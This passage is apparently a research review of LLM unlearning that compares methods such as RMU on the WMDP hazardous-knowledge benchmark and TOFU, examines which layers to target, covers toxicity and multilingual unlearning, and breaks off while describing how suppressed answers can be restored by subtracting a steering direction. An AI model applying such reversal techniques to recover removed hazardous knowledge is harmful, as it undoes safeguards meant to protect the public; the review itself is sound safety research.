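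A target layer that suits facts in a base model may therefore suit its post-trained version too, but refusal would require a new search. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) draw on these results to argue that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxicity require different methods. An objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while one that acted on separate toxicity directions at several depths reduced it by 6% to 24%. This supports using different methods, but only weakly supports the explanation based on Du and colleagues' results, because they didn't study toxicity, which differs from refusal.

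### Storing, reading and changing a fact

Suppose the MLP in layer 6 adds the vector (3, 0), which stands for Paris, at "Tower", and attention in layer 20 reads it. Someone then edits layer 12 so that it adds (−3, 3) at the same position. Attention in layer 20 now reads (0, 3), which stands for Rome, and the model answers "Rome". The weights in layer 6 still store the old fact, and a probe could decode "Paris" from the states after layers 6 to 11.

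The fact's location could be layer 6, where the model stores it, layer 12, where a change takes effect, or layer 20, where the model reads it. Causal tracing of the original model wouldn't single out any of these layers, because restoring the state at "Tower" after any layer from 6 to 19 would bring "Paris" back. Zeroing MLP outputs comes closer to finding where the model stores the fact, and blocking attention comes closer to finding where the model reads it, but only an edit can show where a change takes effect.

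Editing any layer that acts before attention reads the subject can change the model's answer. Removing the fact is harder because it requires changing every component that writes "Paris" at the "Tower" token or supplies it later, which could include several MLPs and some attention heads. In an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether they have found all these components, because nobody knows in advance where the fact is stored.

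## Unlearning at one chosen layer

Researchers can't locate every component that stores a fact, but they can try to make those components useless. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to replace its hidden states at one target layer with a meaningless vector whenever a text is about a chosen subject. The layers above may still store facts about the subject, but their input no longer contains the information needed to retrieve them. Users of RMU and its many successors must choose a layer, and studies disagree about which one works best.

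### Replacing hidden states with a random vector

RMU starts by drawing a vector with random entries between 0 and 1 and scaling it to length 1. This vector, u, stays the same throughout training. Two losses then act on the hidden states at the target layer l. Dang, Pham and colleagues write them as follows in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025):

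L_forget = average over forget texts x of |h_l(x) − c·u|²

L_retain = average over retain texts x of |h_l(x) − h*_l(x)|²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here h_l(x) is the average hidden state over the tokens of text x, and h*_l(x) is the same average in a frozen copy of the original model. The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets the weight of the retain loss.

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, so the target is (3, 4). A forget text at (1, 0) contributes 2² + 4² = 20 to the loss. If a retain text moves from (0, 2) to (0.1, 2), the squared distance is only 0.01, but multiplying it by α = 1,200, the value Dang and colleagues used, adds 12 to the loss. Training therefore tends to produce changes that affect forget texts and barely affect other texts.

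This version averages over tokens first, so the forget loss could reach zero while individual tokens keep quite different states. Atil and colleagues give a stricter version that sums the squared distances for all tokens.

A loss on h_l, the hidden state at layer l, can change only layers up to l, because later layers don't affect h_l and so receive no gradient. In Zephyr-7B, a 32-layer chat model, RMU usually targets layer 7 and changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. All higher layers keep their original weights, including any facts stored there, which is one reason to doubt that RMU removes knowledge permanently. Because the target layer limits which weights can change, moving it also affects both which hidden states RMU modifies and which weights it can train to do so.

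*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU's choice of layers came from an empirical search. RMU's success at layer 7 is therefore not evidence that the model stores the knowledge there.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The forget sets are separate collections of texts on these subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten this knowledge should get about 25% right.

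Researchers usually combine WMDP with MMLU to check whether the model has kept its general knowledge. The retain set is often WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives Dang and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, in percent. The figures for the three other methods (LLMU, SCRUB and SSD) come from Li and colleagues.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
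| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| Three other unlearning methods | 43.8 to 59.5 | 35.0 to 39.5 | 40.7 to 51.2 |
| RMU, layer 7 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

RMU reduces accuracy on the hazardous questions to nearly chance and lowers the MMLU score by only 1.3 points. That score is an average over many subjects, so accuracy could still have fallen by more in a neighbouring subject such as virology.

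Nobody can retrain a model like Zephyr without its hazardous knowledge, so WMDP has no oracle model for comparison. The TOFU benchmark avoids this problem by using facts that no model could have learned elsewhere. It contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, whose biographies GPT-4 generated. For example, the answer to a question about a popular book by Hsiao Yun-Hwa is *Artistic Authority: Leading with Creativity*. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a model on the whole collection and then try to make it forget some of the authors. They fine-tune another copy on only the remaining authors to get the oracle.

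The difference matters for RMU. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) compared it with five other methods on TOFU, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RMU gave the true answers the lowest probability, 0.3%, but it also had the lowest overall forgetting score, which measures how far a model has moved from its original behaviour towards the oracle's. A model that had never been trained on text about Hsiao Yun-Hwa would probably produce a plausible made-up title, whereas Dang and colleagues describe RMU's output on forgotten subjects as wrong or nonsensical. WMDP can't detect this difference, because a model that produces nonsense and one that was never trained on the subject both score about 25%.

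### How long the target vector has to be

Dang and colleagues tested several values of c at layer 7. A larger c lowered accuracy on WMDP, but also on MMLU. It also made the hidden states of forget texts point more nearly in the direction of u, with cosine similarities close to 1 for c = 5 and c = 10. Simple geometry would produce this pattern. If training leaves a remainder of length 1 at right angles to u, the similarity is

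c / √(c² + 1)

which is 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.98 for c = 5. Dang and colleagues offer a different derivation, but theirs gives the best c for a given angle between u and the original hidden states. It doesn't show how c affects the angle after training.

When all forget texts have nearly the same hidden state, the later layers have little information to distinguish them. Dang and colleagues found that the model's highest token scores fell, so it was less confident in its answers. They also argue that the similar hidden states protect the model from attacks that use gradients to search for a prompt that recovers the knowledge, since changing a word in the prompt hardly affects the state at the target layer.

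They then kept c at 6.5 and moved the target layer from the third layer up to the last. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the hidden states of forget texts were shorter than 6.5 before training and grew towards that length. In the later layers, the hidden states were already longer than 6.5, and training barely changed their length.

A likely reason for the failure is that the trained layers would have to cancel what earlier layers have added. The forget loss alone doesn't explain it, since its minimum is at c·u however long the hidden state is. Suppose a state has length 40 and is perpendicular to u. To reach a target c·u of length 6.5, the three trained layers would have to add a vector of length 40.5 that points almost directly against the state. That vector would be different for every text, except for any part the hidden states share. For a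 state of length 2, the vector would have length 6.8 and point mostly along u, so nearly the same vector would work for all forget texts.

Adaptive RMU avoids the need for cancellation by making the target longer than the state it replaces. It sets

c = β · |h*_l(x)|

and Dang and colleagues used β = 5. For the state of length 40, the target then has length 200, and the vector that the layers have to add is again mostly along u.

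This improved forgetting at most layers. Compared with ordinary RMU, average accuracy on the biology questions was 13.1 points lower at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6 points lower at layers 11 to 31. For cybersecurity, the differences were 3.6 and 9.6 points. Ordinary RMU had already worked in the early layers and mostly failed in the later ones, so the similar gains in biology left the early layers ahead. The length of the target therefore explains only part of their advantage on these questions. Some of the rest could come from using the same β at every layer.

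In another experiment with a similar result, Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the hidden states and measured how much the outputs of later layers changed relative to their size. The outputs of deeper layers changed less, which is consistent with the residual stream growing with depth. Comparing target layers at one fixed strength therefore favours the early ones.

### Four other ways to choose layers

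Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, tested layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 of a 26-layer Gemma 2 model. At each layer, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the dictionary vectors most relevant to cybersecurity texts. Without changing any weights, they then shifted the hidden states along the top 10, 50 or 100 of these vectors while the model answered WMDP questions. Accuracy fell most when they shifted the states at layer 3, and the effect weakened steadily with depth.

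This comparison measured only the loss of accuracy on WMDP, so it can't distinguish forgetting from general damage. Wang and colleagues' later results make general damage plausible. Shifting the states at layer 3 along a single vector related to cyber threats lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 29.9% on WMDP, from 56.8% to 35.8% on MMLU, and from 43.8% to 0 on the math word problems of GSM8K. In earlier experiments on removing layers, damage near the input also harmed everything the model does. If Wang and colleagues used the same strength at every layer, that would favour layer 3 as well, because the residual stream grows with depth and a shift of the same size is relatively larger in early layers.

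Their own unlearning method also uses layer 3 but is much gentler. It keeps RMU's two losses but draws the random target only from directions largely unrelated to the forget set. It also penalizes weight changes outside the directions most relevant to the forget set. WMDP accuracy fell to 23.9%, versus 27.1% with RMU, and MMLU accuracy was 55.6%, versus 56.0%. Both methods trained MLP weights in layers 1 to 3. The gain over RMU is small, especially since any reduction below chance (25%) means little.

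Tang and Khanna found the best results at the opposite end of the network. They add a contrastive loss to other unlearning methods to separate the hidden states of forget and retain texts. Let a be the hidden state of a forget text, p that of a paraphrase of it and n that of a retain text. For each such triple the loss is

ℓ = −2τ log σ((cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)) / τ)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and τ controls how sharply the loss falls as the gap grows. With τ = 0.1, a text with similarities of 0.9 to its paraphrase and 0.8 to the retain text has a loss of 0.063. If the second similarity drops to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.0005. Each training step moves a towards p and away from n. Forget texts thus stay similar to their paraphrases, whereas RMU would make them all alike.

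Tang and Khanna applied this loss at five layers of the 32-layer Llama model. They used it with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set, and with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and retained utility, and all figures are percentages.

| Layer of the contrastive loss | SimNPO: forgetting | SimNPO: utility | SimNPO: combined | NPO: combined |
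|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 74.2 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 66.0 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| 23 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 80.3 | 74.3 |
| 26 | 95.7 | 67.0 | 78.8 | 73.2 |
| 29 | 86.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| 32 | 97.2 | 69.8 | 81.3 | 76.6 |

They conclude that performance gets worse at earlier layers, and attribute this to later layers holding higher-level concepts while earlier ones hold knowledge that the forget and retain sets share. The table doesn't show this trend. With both methods, the combined score is lowest at layer 29, just three layers below the best one, and adding the contrastive loss at layer 29 is worse than leaving it out. With SimNPO, forgetting is strongest at layer 20, and layer 32 has the best combined score only because it preserves more utility. It leads layer 23 by 0.9 points, but in another test, changing how they selected the retain texts for comparison moved the score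 by up to 1.2 points.

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, don't fix a depth in advance. Their method, FOM-UL, scores each layer by

score(l) = |gradient of the forget loss at layer l| / |gradient of the retain loss at layer l|

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradients are 4 and 8 at one layer and 3 and 1 at another, the scores are 0.5 and 3. The method prefers the second layer because changing it should affect the retain set less. It trains only the highest-scoring layers and adds more if the model still reproduces forget texts. The losses act on the model's output, so FOM-UL chooses which weights to change and has no target layer in RMU's sense.

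Training the high-scoring layers gave a better balance between forgetting and utility than training only early layers or a larger set. This is some evidence against always choosing early layers and would fit the view that middle to late layers work best, but the score itself doesn't favour any depth. The score also leaves out the directions of the gradients. If the forget gradient is (3, 0) and the retain gradient is (0, 3), the score is only 1, even though a small step along the forget gradient would hardly affect the retain loss.

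The reported numbers may also be unreliable. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B has exactly the same four scores and standard deviations on TOFU and three other datasets, which is very unlikely if each dataset was measured separately.

KUDA, a method by Fang and colleagues, applies causal tracing to each layer's MLP output and uses a sliding window to select layers with a large effect. It trains the second MLP matrix in these layers. Its forget loss moves the hidden states away from their original positions instead of towards a random vector, and another loss keeps them from moving too far.

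KUDA also restricts the direction of the weight changes to protect other knowledge. Suppose all retain texts give a matrix inputs of the form (x, 0). Changing only the weights that multiply the second number then doesn't change the matrix's outputs for these texts. Real inputs rarely leave a direction completely unused, so KUDA allows changes that affect these outputs slightly. Fang and colleagues report nearly complete removal, with a utility loss of 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, a benchmark that uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles.

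These results don't show that causal tracing found the best layers, because the forget loss and the restriction on weight changes may explain much of the success. Hase and colleagues' doubts are about tracing single facts, so they apply less to KUDA, which chooses layers for a whole forget set. But tracing also did poorly in Guo and colleagues' experiments on whole datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

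| Study | What the researchers changed | Forget data | Layers compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | hidden states, towards a random vector of fixed length | WMDP biology and cybersecurity | 3 to 31 of 32 | 3 to 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | hidden states, along sparse-autoencoder vectors | WMDP cybersecurity | six of 26, from 3 to 23 | 3 |
| Tang and Khanna | hidden states, away from those of retain texts | TOFU | five of 32, from 20 to 32 | 32 |
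| Ranjan and colleagues | weights of selected layers | TOFU and others | high-scoring, early-only and larger sets | high ratio of forget to retain gradient |
| Fang and colleagues | hidden states, away from their original positions | WMDP and MUSE | windows ranked by causal tracing | high MLP effect (used to select layers) |

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Tang and Khanna tested only layers at depths of 0.63 or more, so their result can't contradict those of Wang and colleagues or Dang and colleagues, who found the best layers at depths below 0.35.

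The objectives also suit different depths. RMU and steering disrupt hidden states, and a disruption near the input affects all the layers above it. The contrastive loss is used to separate two groups of texts. Applying it at layer 32 can change weights throughout the network, but applying it at layer 20 can change only those in the first 20 layers. An advantage of the last layer could therefore come from the number of trainable weights rather than from what that layer encodes.

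The forget and retain sets may matter just as much. Texts about pathogens or malware use a different vocabulary from Wikipedia articles, and word identity is easy to decode in early layers, so RMU at layer 7 may only need to respond to technical terms. In TOFU, both sets consist of questions about fictitious authors and differ mainly in names and biographical details, so it would be harder to treat them differently in early layers without damaging the retain set. The model also learned TOFU's facts recently, through fine-tuning, and may store them differently from knowledge acquired in its original training.

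Finally, the metrics measure different things. WMDP accuracy falls whether the model forgets a subject or stops working altogether. Tang and Khanna's score includes retained utility, which is why the last layer ranked first with SimNPO.

These studies differ in too many ways to show that hazardous knowledge belongs to early layers and biographical facts to late ones. A fair test would apply the same objective to both kinds of data at every depth, scale its strength to the length of the hidden states, and train the same number of weights for each target layer. Adaptive RMU comes closest, since it trains three layers whichever layer is targeted and adjusts to the length of the hidden states, but Dang and colleagues used it only on hazardous knowledge.

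### Toxicity and the case for several layers

Atil and colleagues question whether a single target layer is enough for every kind of unlearning. Their toxicity objective, which acts at several layers, reduced toxicity far more than an objective designed for hazardous knowledge did. To find the directions for this objective, they trained logistic-regression probes to recognize toxic text from the last token's hidden state at each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and similarities were lower among the early layers than among the late ones.

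The researchers conclude that toxicity "rotates substantially across depth". A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so a direction from one layer would be a poor guide to the direction at another. But random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of less than 0.02, so the probes are still far more similar than chance. Some of the difference may also come from how the probes are fitted, since logistic regression adjusts its direction to whatever else varies at a layer. Comparing two probes trained on different texts at the same layer would show how much of the angle is due to depth.

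Their forget loss uses a separate direction w_i at each of nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the network:

L_forget = average over toxic texts of Σ_i (h_i · w_i)²

If h_i = (3, 4) and w_i = (1, 0), layer i adds 9 to the loss, and the nearest hidden state with zero loss is (0, 4). So training only has to remove the component of the hidden state along w_i, whereas RMU replaces the whole state. Applying the loss at several layers should make it harder for toxicity suppressed at one layer to return at another.

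The forget set consisted of toxic sentences, and the test measured how toxic the models' continuations of difficult prompts were. Atil and colleagues used the same dataset, TRuST, for the probes and for the classifier that scored the continuations. The reduction in toxicity may therefore be partly specific to TRuST's definition of toxicity.

One experiment varied the number of layers from one to nine in Llama 3.1 8B to see how many are needed. With one or two layers, toxicity stayed near its original level. Groups of three or more reduced it further on average, but adding layers didn't always help. Results also differed widely between groups of the same size, so the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. The better groups tended to include middle and late layers.

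The loss at individual layers during training is harder to interpret. It decreased most consistently in Mistral. In Llama it rose in the early layers and fell in the others, while in Olmo 3 it rose sharply in the late layers and fell elsewhere. In Qwen 2.5 the loss at some late layers ended above 80. Toxicity fell in all four models, so reducing it can't require removing the toxic component at every chosen layer. At the start of training, the loss was usually highest in the late layers, which Atil and colleagues attribute to a stronger toxicity signal there. Hidden states with larger norms could also explain this, because the loss grows with the square of the norm unless the probes' weights shrink to match.

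For hazardous knowledge, Atil and colleagues modified RMU so that its losses depend only on the directions of hidden states, and let training adjust α. They scored each model by multiplying a measure of forgetting by its MMLU accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0. The table gives this score for hazardous knowledge, and its last two columns give the corresponding score for toxicity.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New method | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: new method |
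|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The new method scored 0.00 for hazardous knowledge on Llama. This must mean that MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the method destroyed the model's general knowledge too. A lack of forgetting can't explain the score, because the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.29. Adaptive RMU also destroyed Mistral's general knowledge.

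RMU hardly changed three of the four models, although it had worked well on Zephyr in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Atil and colleagues' settings may have been unsuitable for these models, for example because c was too small for the length of their hidden states. RMU also mostly failed on hazardous knowledge, so its failure on toxicity is weaker evidence that toxicity needs a different method. The test with one to nine layers is better evidence for using several layers, because it kept the type of loss the same, but it covers only Llama, where the toxicity method had its largest gain.

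## Shared middle layers in multilingual models, and unlearning there

A model that has unlearned a fact in English may still output it when prompted in German. Building a forget set in every language would be expensive, and many languages have little text to build one from. But if a model converts all languages into a shared representation in its middle layers, a single change there could remove the fact in every language.

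### English words on the way to Chinese

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for such a common form in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. English makes up 89.7% of these models' training text and Chinese only 0.13%, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so the logit lens can give a probability for each version at every layer. None of the three tasks had English in the prompt. In the translation task, the model sees four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then has to translate a fifth, such as "fleur" (flower). In the repetition task, it repeats a Chinese word. In the cloze task, it fills a gap in a Chinese sentence, such as one about an object used in soccer and basketball. They also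 ran the experiments with German, French and Russian as the output language, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation.

The translation and cloze tasks showed the same three phases in all model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had a noticeable probability, and the predictions were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. Around the middle layer, the probability of the English word rose sharply. It then fell while the probability of the Chinese word rose, slowly at first and then sharply in the last five layers. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of the Chinese and English words rose together, but in the other three languages the English word came first even in the repetition task.

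One possible explanation is that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues favor the explanation that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words of any language, but these concepts happen to lie closer to English words. Suppose the first number in a hidden state stands for the concept of a flower and the second for Chinese. The output vectors are (3, 0) for "flower" and (2, 2) for the Chinese word. A middle-layer state of (2, 0) contains no information about language, yet its scores for the two words are 6 and 4, so the lens makes the English word about seven times as probable as the Chinese one. If a later layer adds (0, 2), the scores become 6 and 8, and the Chinese word is about seven times as probable as the English one.

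Both explanations lead to much the same prediction for unlearning. If all languages pass through the same middle layers, a change there should affect all of them, whether or not the shared form is English.

### How much the languages share

Later work mostly supports a shared space. *LangFIR* (2026) cites activation patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025) that separated a word's language from its concept in intermediate layers, and a finding by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) that language-specific structure emerges mainly in later layers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the logit lens to mathematics problems in many languages and reports that the rank of the correct answer changes with depth in much the same way in each language.

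The role of English is less certain. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three methods of identifying the language of a hidden state, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. Two were the logit lens and the tuned lens. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the final output and could turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese one. The third method fitted one cluster of hidden states per language at each layer and calculated which cluster a new state most resembled.

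For the same hidden states, between depths 0.5 and 0.75, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the clusters did, while the clusters favoured the languages of the task. The gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. Both results can be correct. In the example, a state of (2, 0.2) would still decode as "flower", but the small second number would mark it as coming from a Chinese prompt. The English signal was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya-23 and weakest in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

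*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) finds similar layers using the logit lens and patching. In prompts that go from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, English function words rise from 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fall to 3% by layer 33. In prompts from English to Russian, Cyrillic text stays at 5% to 10% until layer 23 and reaches 97% at layer 33. The paper describes the middle layers as setting a default of English or another common Latin-script language. However, some of this English could come from the prompts. That was not possible in Wendler and colleagues' experiments.

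The middle layers are therefore shared across languages but probably still carry some language-specific information. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) concludes that such features are "everywhere", although most of the earlier studies it reviews found them mainly in the first and last layers.

### When forgetting stays in one language

Ordinary unlearning makes limited use of any representations the languages share. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reports that its effects stay mostly within the training language, with partial transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests why: forgetting may transfer if languages use overlapping parameters for a fact, but traces can remain in other languages where the overlap is incomplete.

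Unlearning in one language can also damage a model's knowledge in others. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) includes a test in which a model should forget facts in one language only. After training with NPO in Arabic, the score for knowledge the model should have kept was 0.596 in Arabic but averaged 0.030 in the other languages.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, attribute both problems to the choice of layer. In a pilot experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, with high-school chemistry as the forget set and history and law as the retain set. They then applied RMU at layer 2 and at layer 30 of 32, using only the English, Spanish and Portuguese versions of the questions.

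Unlearning at layer 2 reduced chemistry accuracy to between 0% and 2% in every language. But it also reduced accuracy on history and law, from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian, but only from 84% to 63% in English. RMU's retain loss had evidently protected only the languages it was trained on. Unlearning at layer 30 didn't reduce accuracy on history and law, but it didn't remove chemistry knowledge either, and accuracy on English chemistry stayed at 86.0%.

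### Measuring which layers are language-agnostic

The researchers concluded that unlearning is best done in the layers where the model represents different languages most similarly. Their method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), finds these layers with two measures.

The first is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take the same N questions in two languages, and let K be the table of dot products between the hidden states of every pair of questions in one language, and M the same table for the other. Then

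CKA = HSIC(K, M) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(M, M))

where HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how far two tables vary together. CKA is 1 if both languages arrange the questions in the same pattern. MUTE averages it over all pairs of languages.

CKA can be high even when a question has different hidden states in two languages. Suppose three English questions have hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and their German translations have (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1). The German points are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees, so CKA is exactly 1, but each question's hidden state differs between the languages. A change along one direction could then affect different questions in each language.

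The other measure, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), tests whether hidden states cluster by language:

LRDS = average cosine similarity of unrelated texts in the same language − average cosine similarity of unrelated texts in different languages

LRDS is near 0 if sharing a language doesn't make two texts more similar, but anisotropy can also bring it close to 0. Suppose every state has length 1 and the similarities are 0.5 within a language and 0 between languages, so LRDS is 0.5. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to all the states, raises the similarities to 0.95 and 0.9. LRDS then falls to 0.05, although the languages are as separate as before. In Llama the lowest value was 0.0039, and some of the dip in the middle layers could come from this effect.

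MUTE selects the layers where CKA is above the model's average and LRDS is at most α times its lowest value. The researchers chose α for each model by looking at the curves. They selected layers 8 to 23 for Llama (α = 2.5), layers 5 to 22 for BLOOM-7b1 (α = 4.4), and layers 19 to 24 for Qwen-2.5-7B (α = 1.5). For RMU, they took the earliest selected layer where CKA is close to its peak, which is layer 9 in Llama, and trained only that layer's weights.

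### Results by language

The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama after RMU at five different layers. Asterisks mark the languages used for unlearning.

| Language | Chemistry: before | Chemistry: layer 9 | History and law: before | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 9 | Layer 16 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English* | 86 | 2 | 84 | 63 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 84 |
| Spanish* | 74 | 2 | 66 | 43 | 56 | 63 | 64 | 66 |
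| Portuguese* | 74 | 1 | 58 | 36 | 54 | 56 | 59 | 58 |
| German | 68 | 1 | 58 | 1 | 35 | 49 | 56 | 58 |
| French | 78 | 1 | 63 | 10 | 49 | 57 | 60 | 63 |
| Hindi | 64 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Italian | 80 | 2 | 62 | 0 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 62 |

Unlearning at layer 9 stops the model from answering chemistry questions in all seven languages while preserving most of its accuracy on history and law, even in the four languages not used for unlearning. Layer 16 works slightly better, with 0% accuracy on chemistry in every language and an average of 57% on the retain set, compared with 55% at layer 9. The averages were almost the same when Li and colleagues unlearned in German, French and Italian instead.

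This is good evidence that the choice of layer matters for RMU on Llama. The proposed explanation for the failure at layer 30, that representations there have split into language-specific subspaces, is less convincing. If that were the reason, RMU should still have worked in English, which was in the training data, but it failed in every language. Varying the learning rate, the regularization and the number of steps did not help. A single late layer may be unable to replace everything the earlier layers have written.

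The experiment also does not establish that the knowledge is gone. Before fine-tuning, Llama got only 12% of the English chemistry questions right. Guessing would be expected to get 25%, so the model must often have failed to answer in the required form. Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct answer at intermediate layers. In English, this probability was 23.0% in the original model, 29.4% after fine-tuning and 1.5% after unlearning at layer 9. They call this result genuine removal, but a model that had never seen the questions should be near 23%. A value of 1.5% suggests that the model no longer treats them as questions to answer.

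Other results in the same paper fit the theory less well:

- In Qwen, layer 12 lies outside the selected region, but RMU there reduced chemistry accuracy from an average of 43% to 2%. At the recommended layer 19 it only fell to 16%. Retain accuracy was 12% and 13%, compared with 15% before unlearning. Layer 23, the paper's example of a "deep" layer where unlearning fails, is inside the region.
- In BLOOM, layer 2 did almost as well as the recommended layer 5, and better than layer 15, which is inside the region. But fine-tuned BLOOM averaged only 8% on the retain set, so there was little utility to lose.
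- SimNPO, whose loss acts on the output, did not destroy the other languages when it trained only an early layer of Llama. At layer 3 it left 1% on chemistry and 60% on the retain set, while at layer 9 it left 0% and 59%.

The collapse at layer 2 therefore seems to come from combining an early layer with RMU's random vector, rather than from early layers alone.

For comparison, the researchers trained all layers at once with gradient ascent, which makes the correct answers less likely. Training on English data alone cut chemistry accuracy to 28% in English but left it at 43% to 55% in the other languages. Training on Hindi data alone affected no other language. Training on all three source languages with a high learning rate removed the chemistry answers but left only 20% accuracy on the retain set. This is a weak baseline for judging the choice of layer, because it also changes the algorithm.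 Training all layers with RMU or SimNPO would have been a fairer comparison.

### Where ordinary unlearning acts

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning that could change every layer. They translated TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the whole benchmark in one language, then used the same or another language to make each model forget 1% of the authors. Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I'm not sure" to the true answer. A separate language model scored whether answers meant the same as the correct ones, and human judges agreed with it 89% of the time.

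The table shows how many points out of 100 Qwen lost when asked about the forgotten authors in the language in which it had learned about them.

| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German (90) | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian (95) | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
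| Turkish (99) | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Transfer depends on direction. Unlearning in English removes over half of what the model learned in Turkish, but unlearning in Turkish removes only 16 points of what it learned in English. Xiang and colleagues say that transfer is stronger from languages with a lot of training data, such as English and Chinese, and between languages that share a script or family. English fits the claim about training data, but Chinese is among the weakest sources in the table. Transfer from English was much stronger in Gemma, at 83 points for Turkish and 42 for Chinese, though these figures come from a single run.

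The Turkish result is surprising because this model scored only 11 when asked about the same authors in English. Xiang and colleagues suspected that it could find the answers from an English question but not express them in English. To test this, they asked questions in one language and told the model to reply in the language of fine-tuning. For a model that had learned the facts in English, this raised the score on German questions by 61 points. Language pairs with larger gains also tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning (rank correlation 0.60). This supports the idea that the languages share a representation and that much of the difficulty is in producing the answer.

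The researchers then compared each question's last-token hidden state before and after unlearning. The cosine similarity between the two states stayed very high for about the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger drop for Chinese. It fell sharply only in the later layers. Unlearning also hardly changed the similarity between an English question and its translations in the early and middle layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the shared space largely intact and mainly suppresses the answer during decoding.

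Small differences from earlier layers can build up in the residual stream, so the late divergence doesn't necessarily mean that only late weights changed. Other measurements also show that, in most languages, the average state for the forget set had shifted by a similar amount at every depth. In Chinese, the states before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10. The part of the change specific to each question, however, grew towards the output.

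### Reversing the suppression

If unlearning adds much the same shift to every question, subtracting the shift should bring back the answers. To estimate it without using the forgotten facts, Xiang and colleagues made another copy of the fine-tuned model forget different authors. The average change in that copy's normalized hidden states on English questions gave a direction g at each layer. In the original unlearned model, they then replaced the hidden state h at several neighbouring layers with

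h − α |h| g

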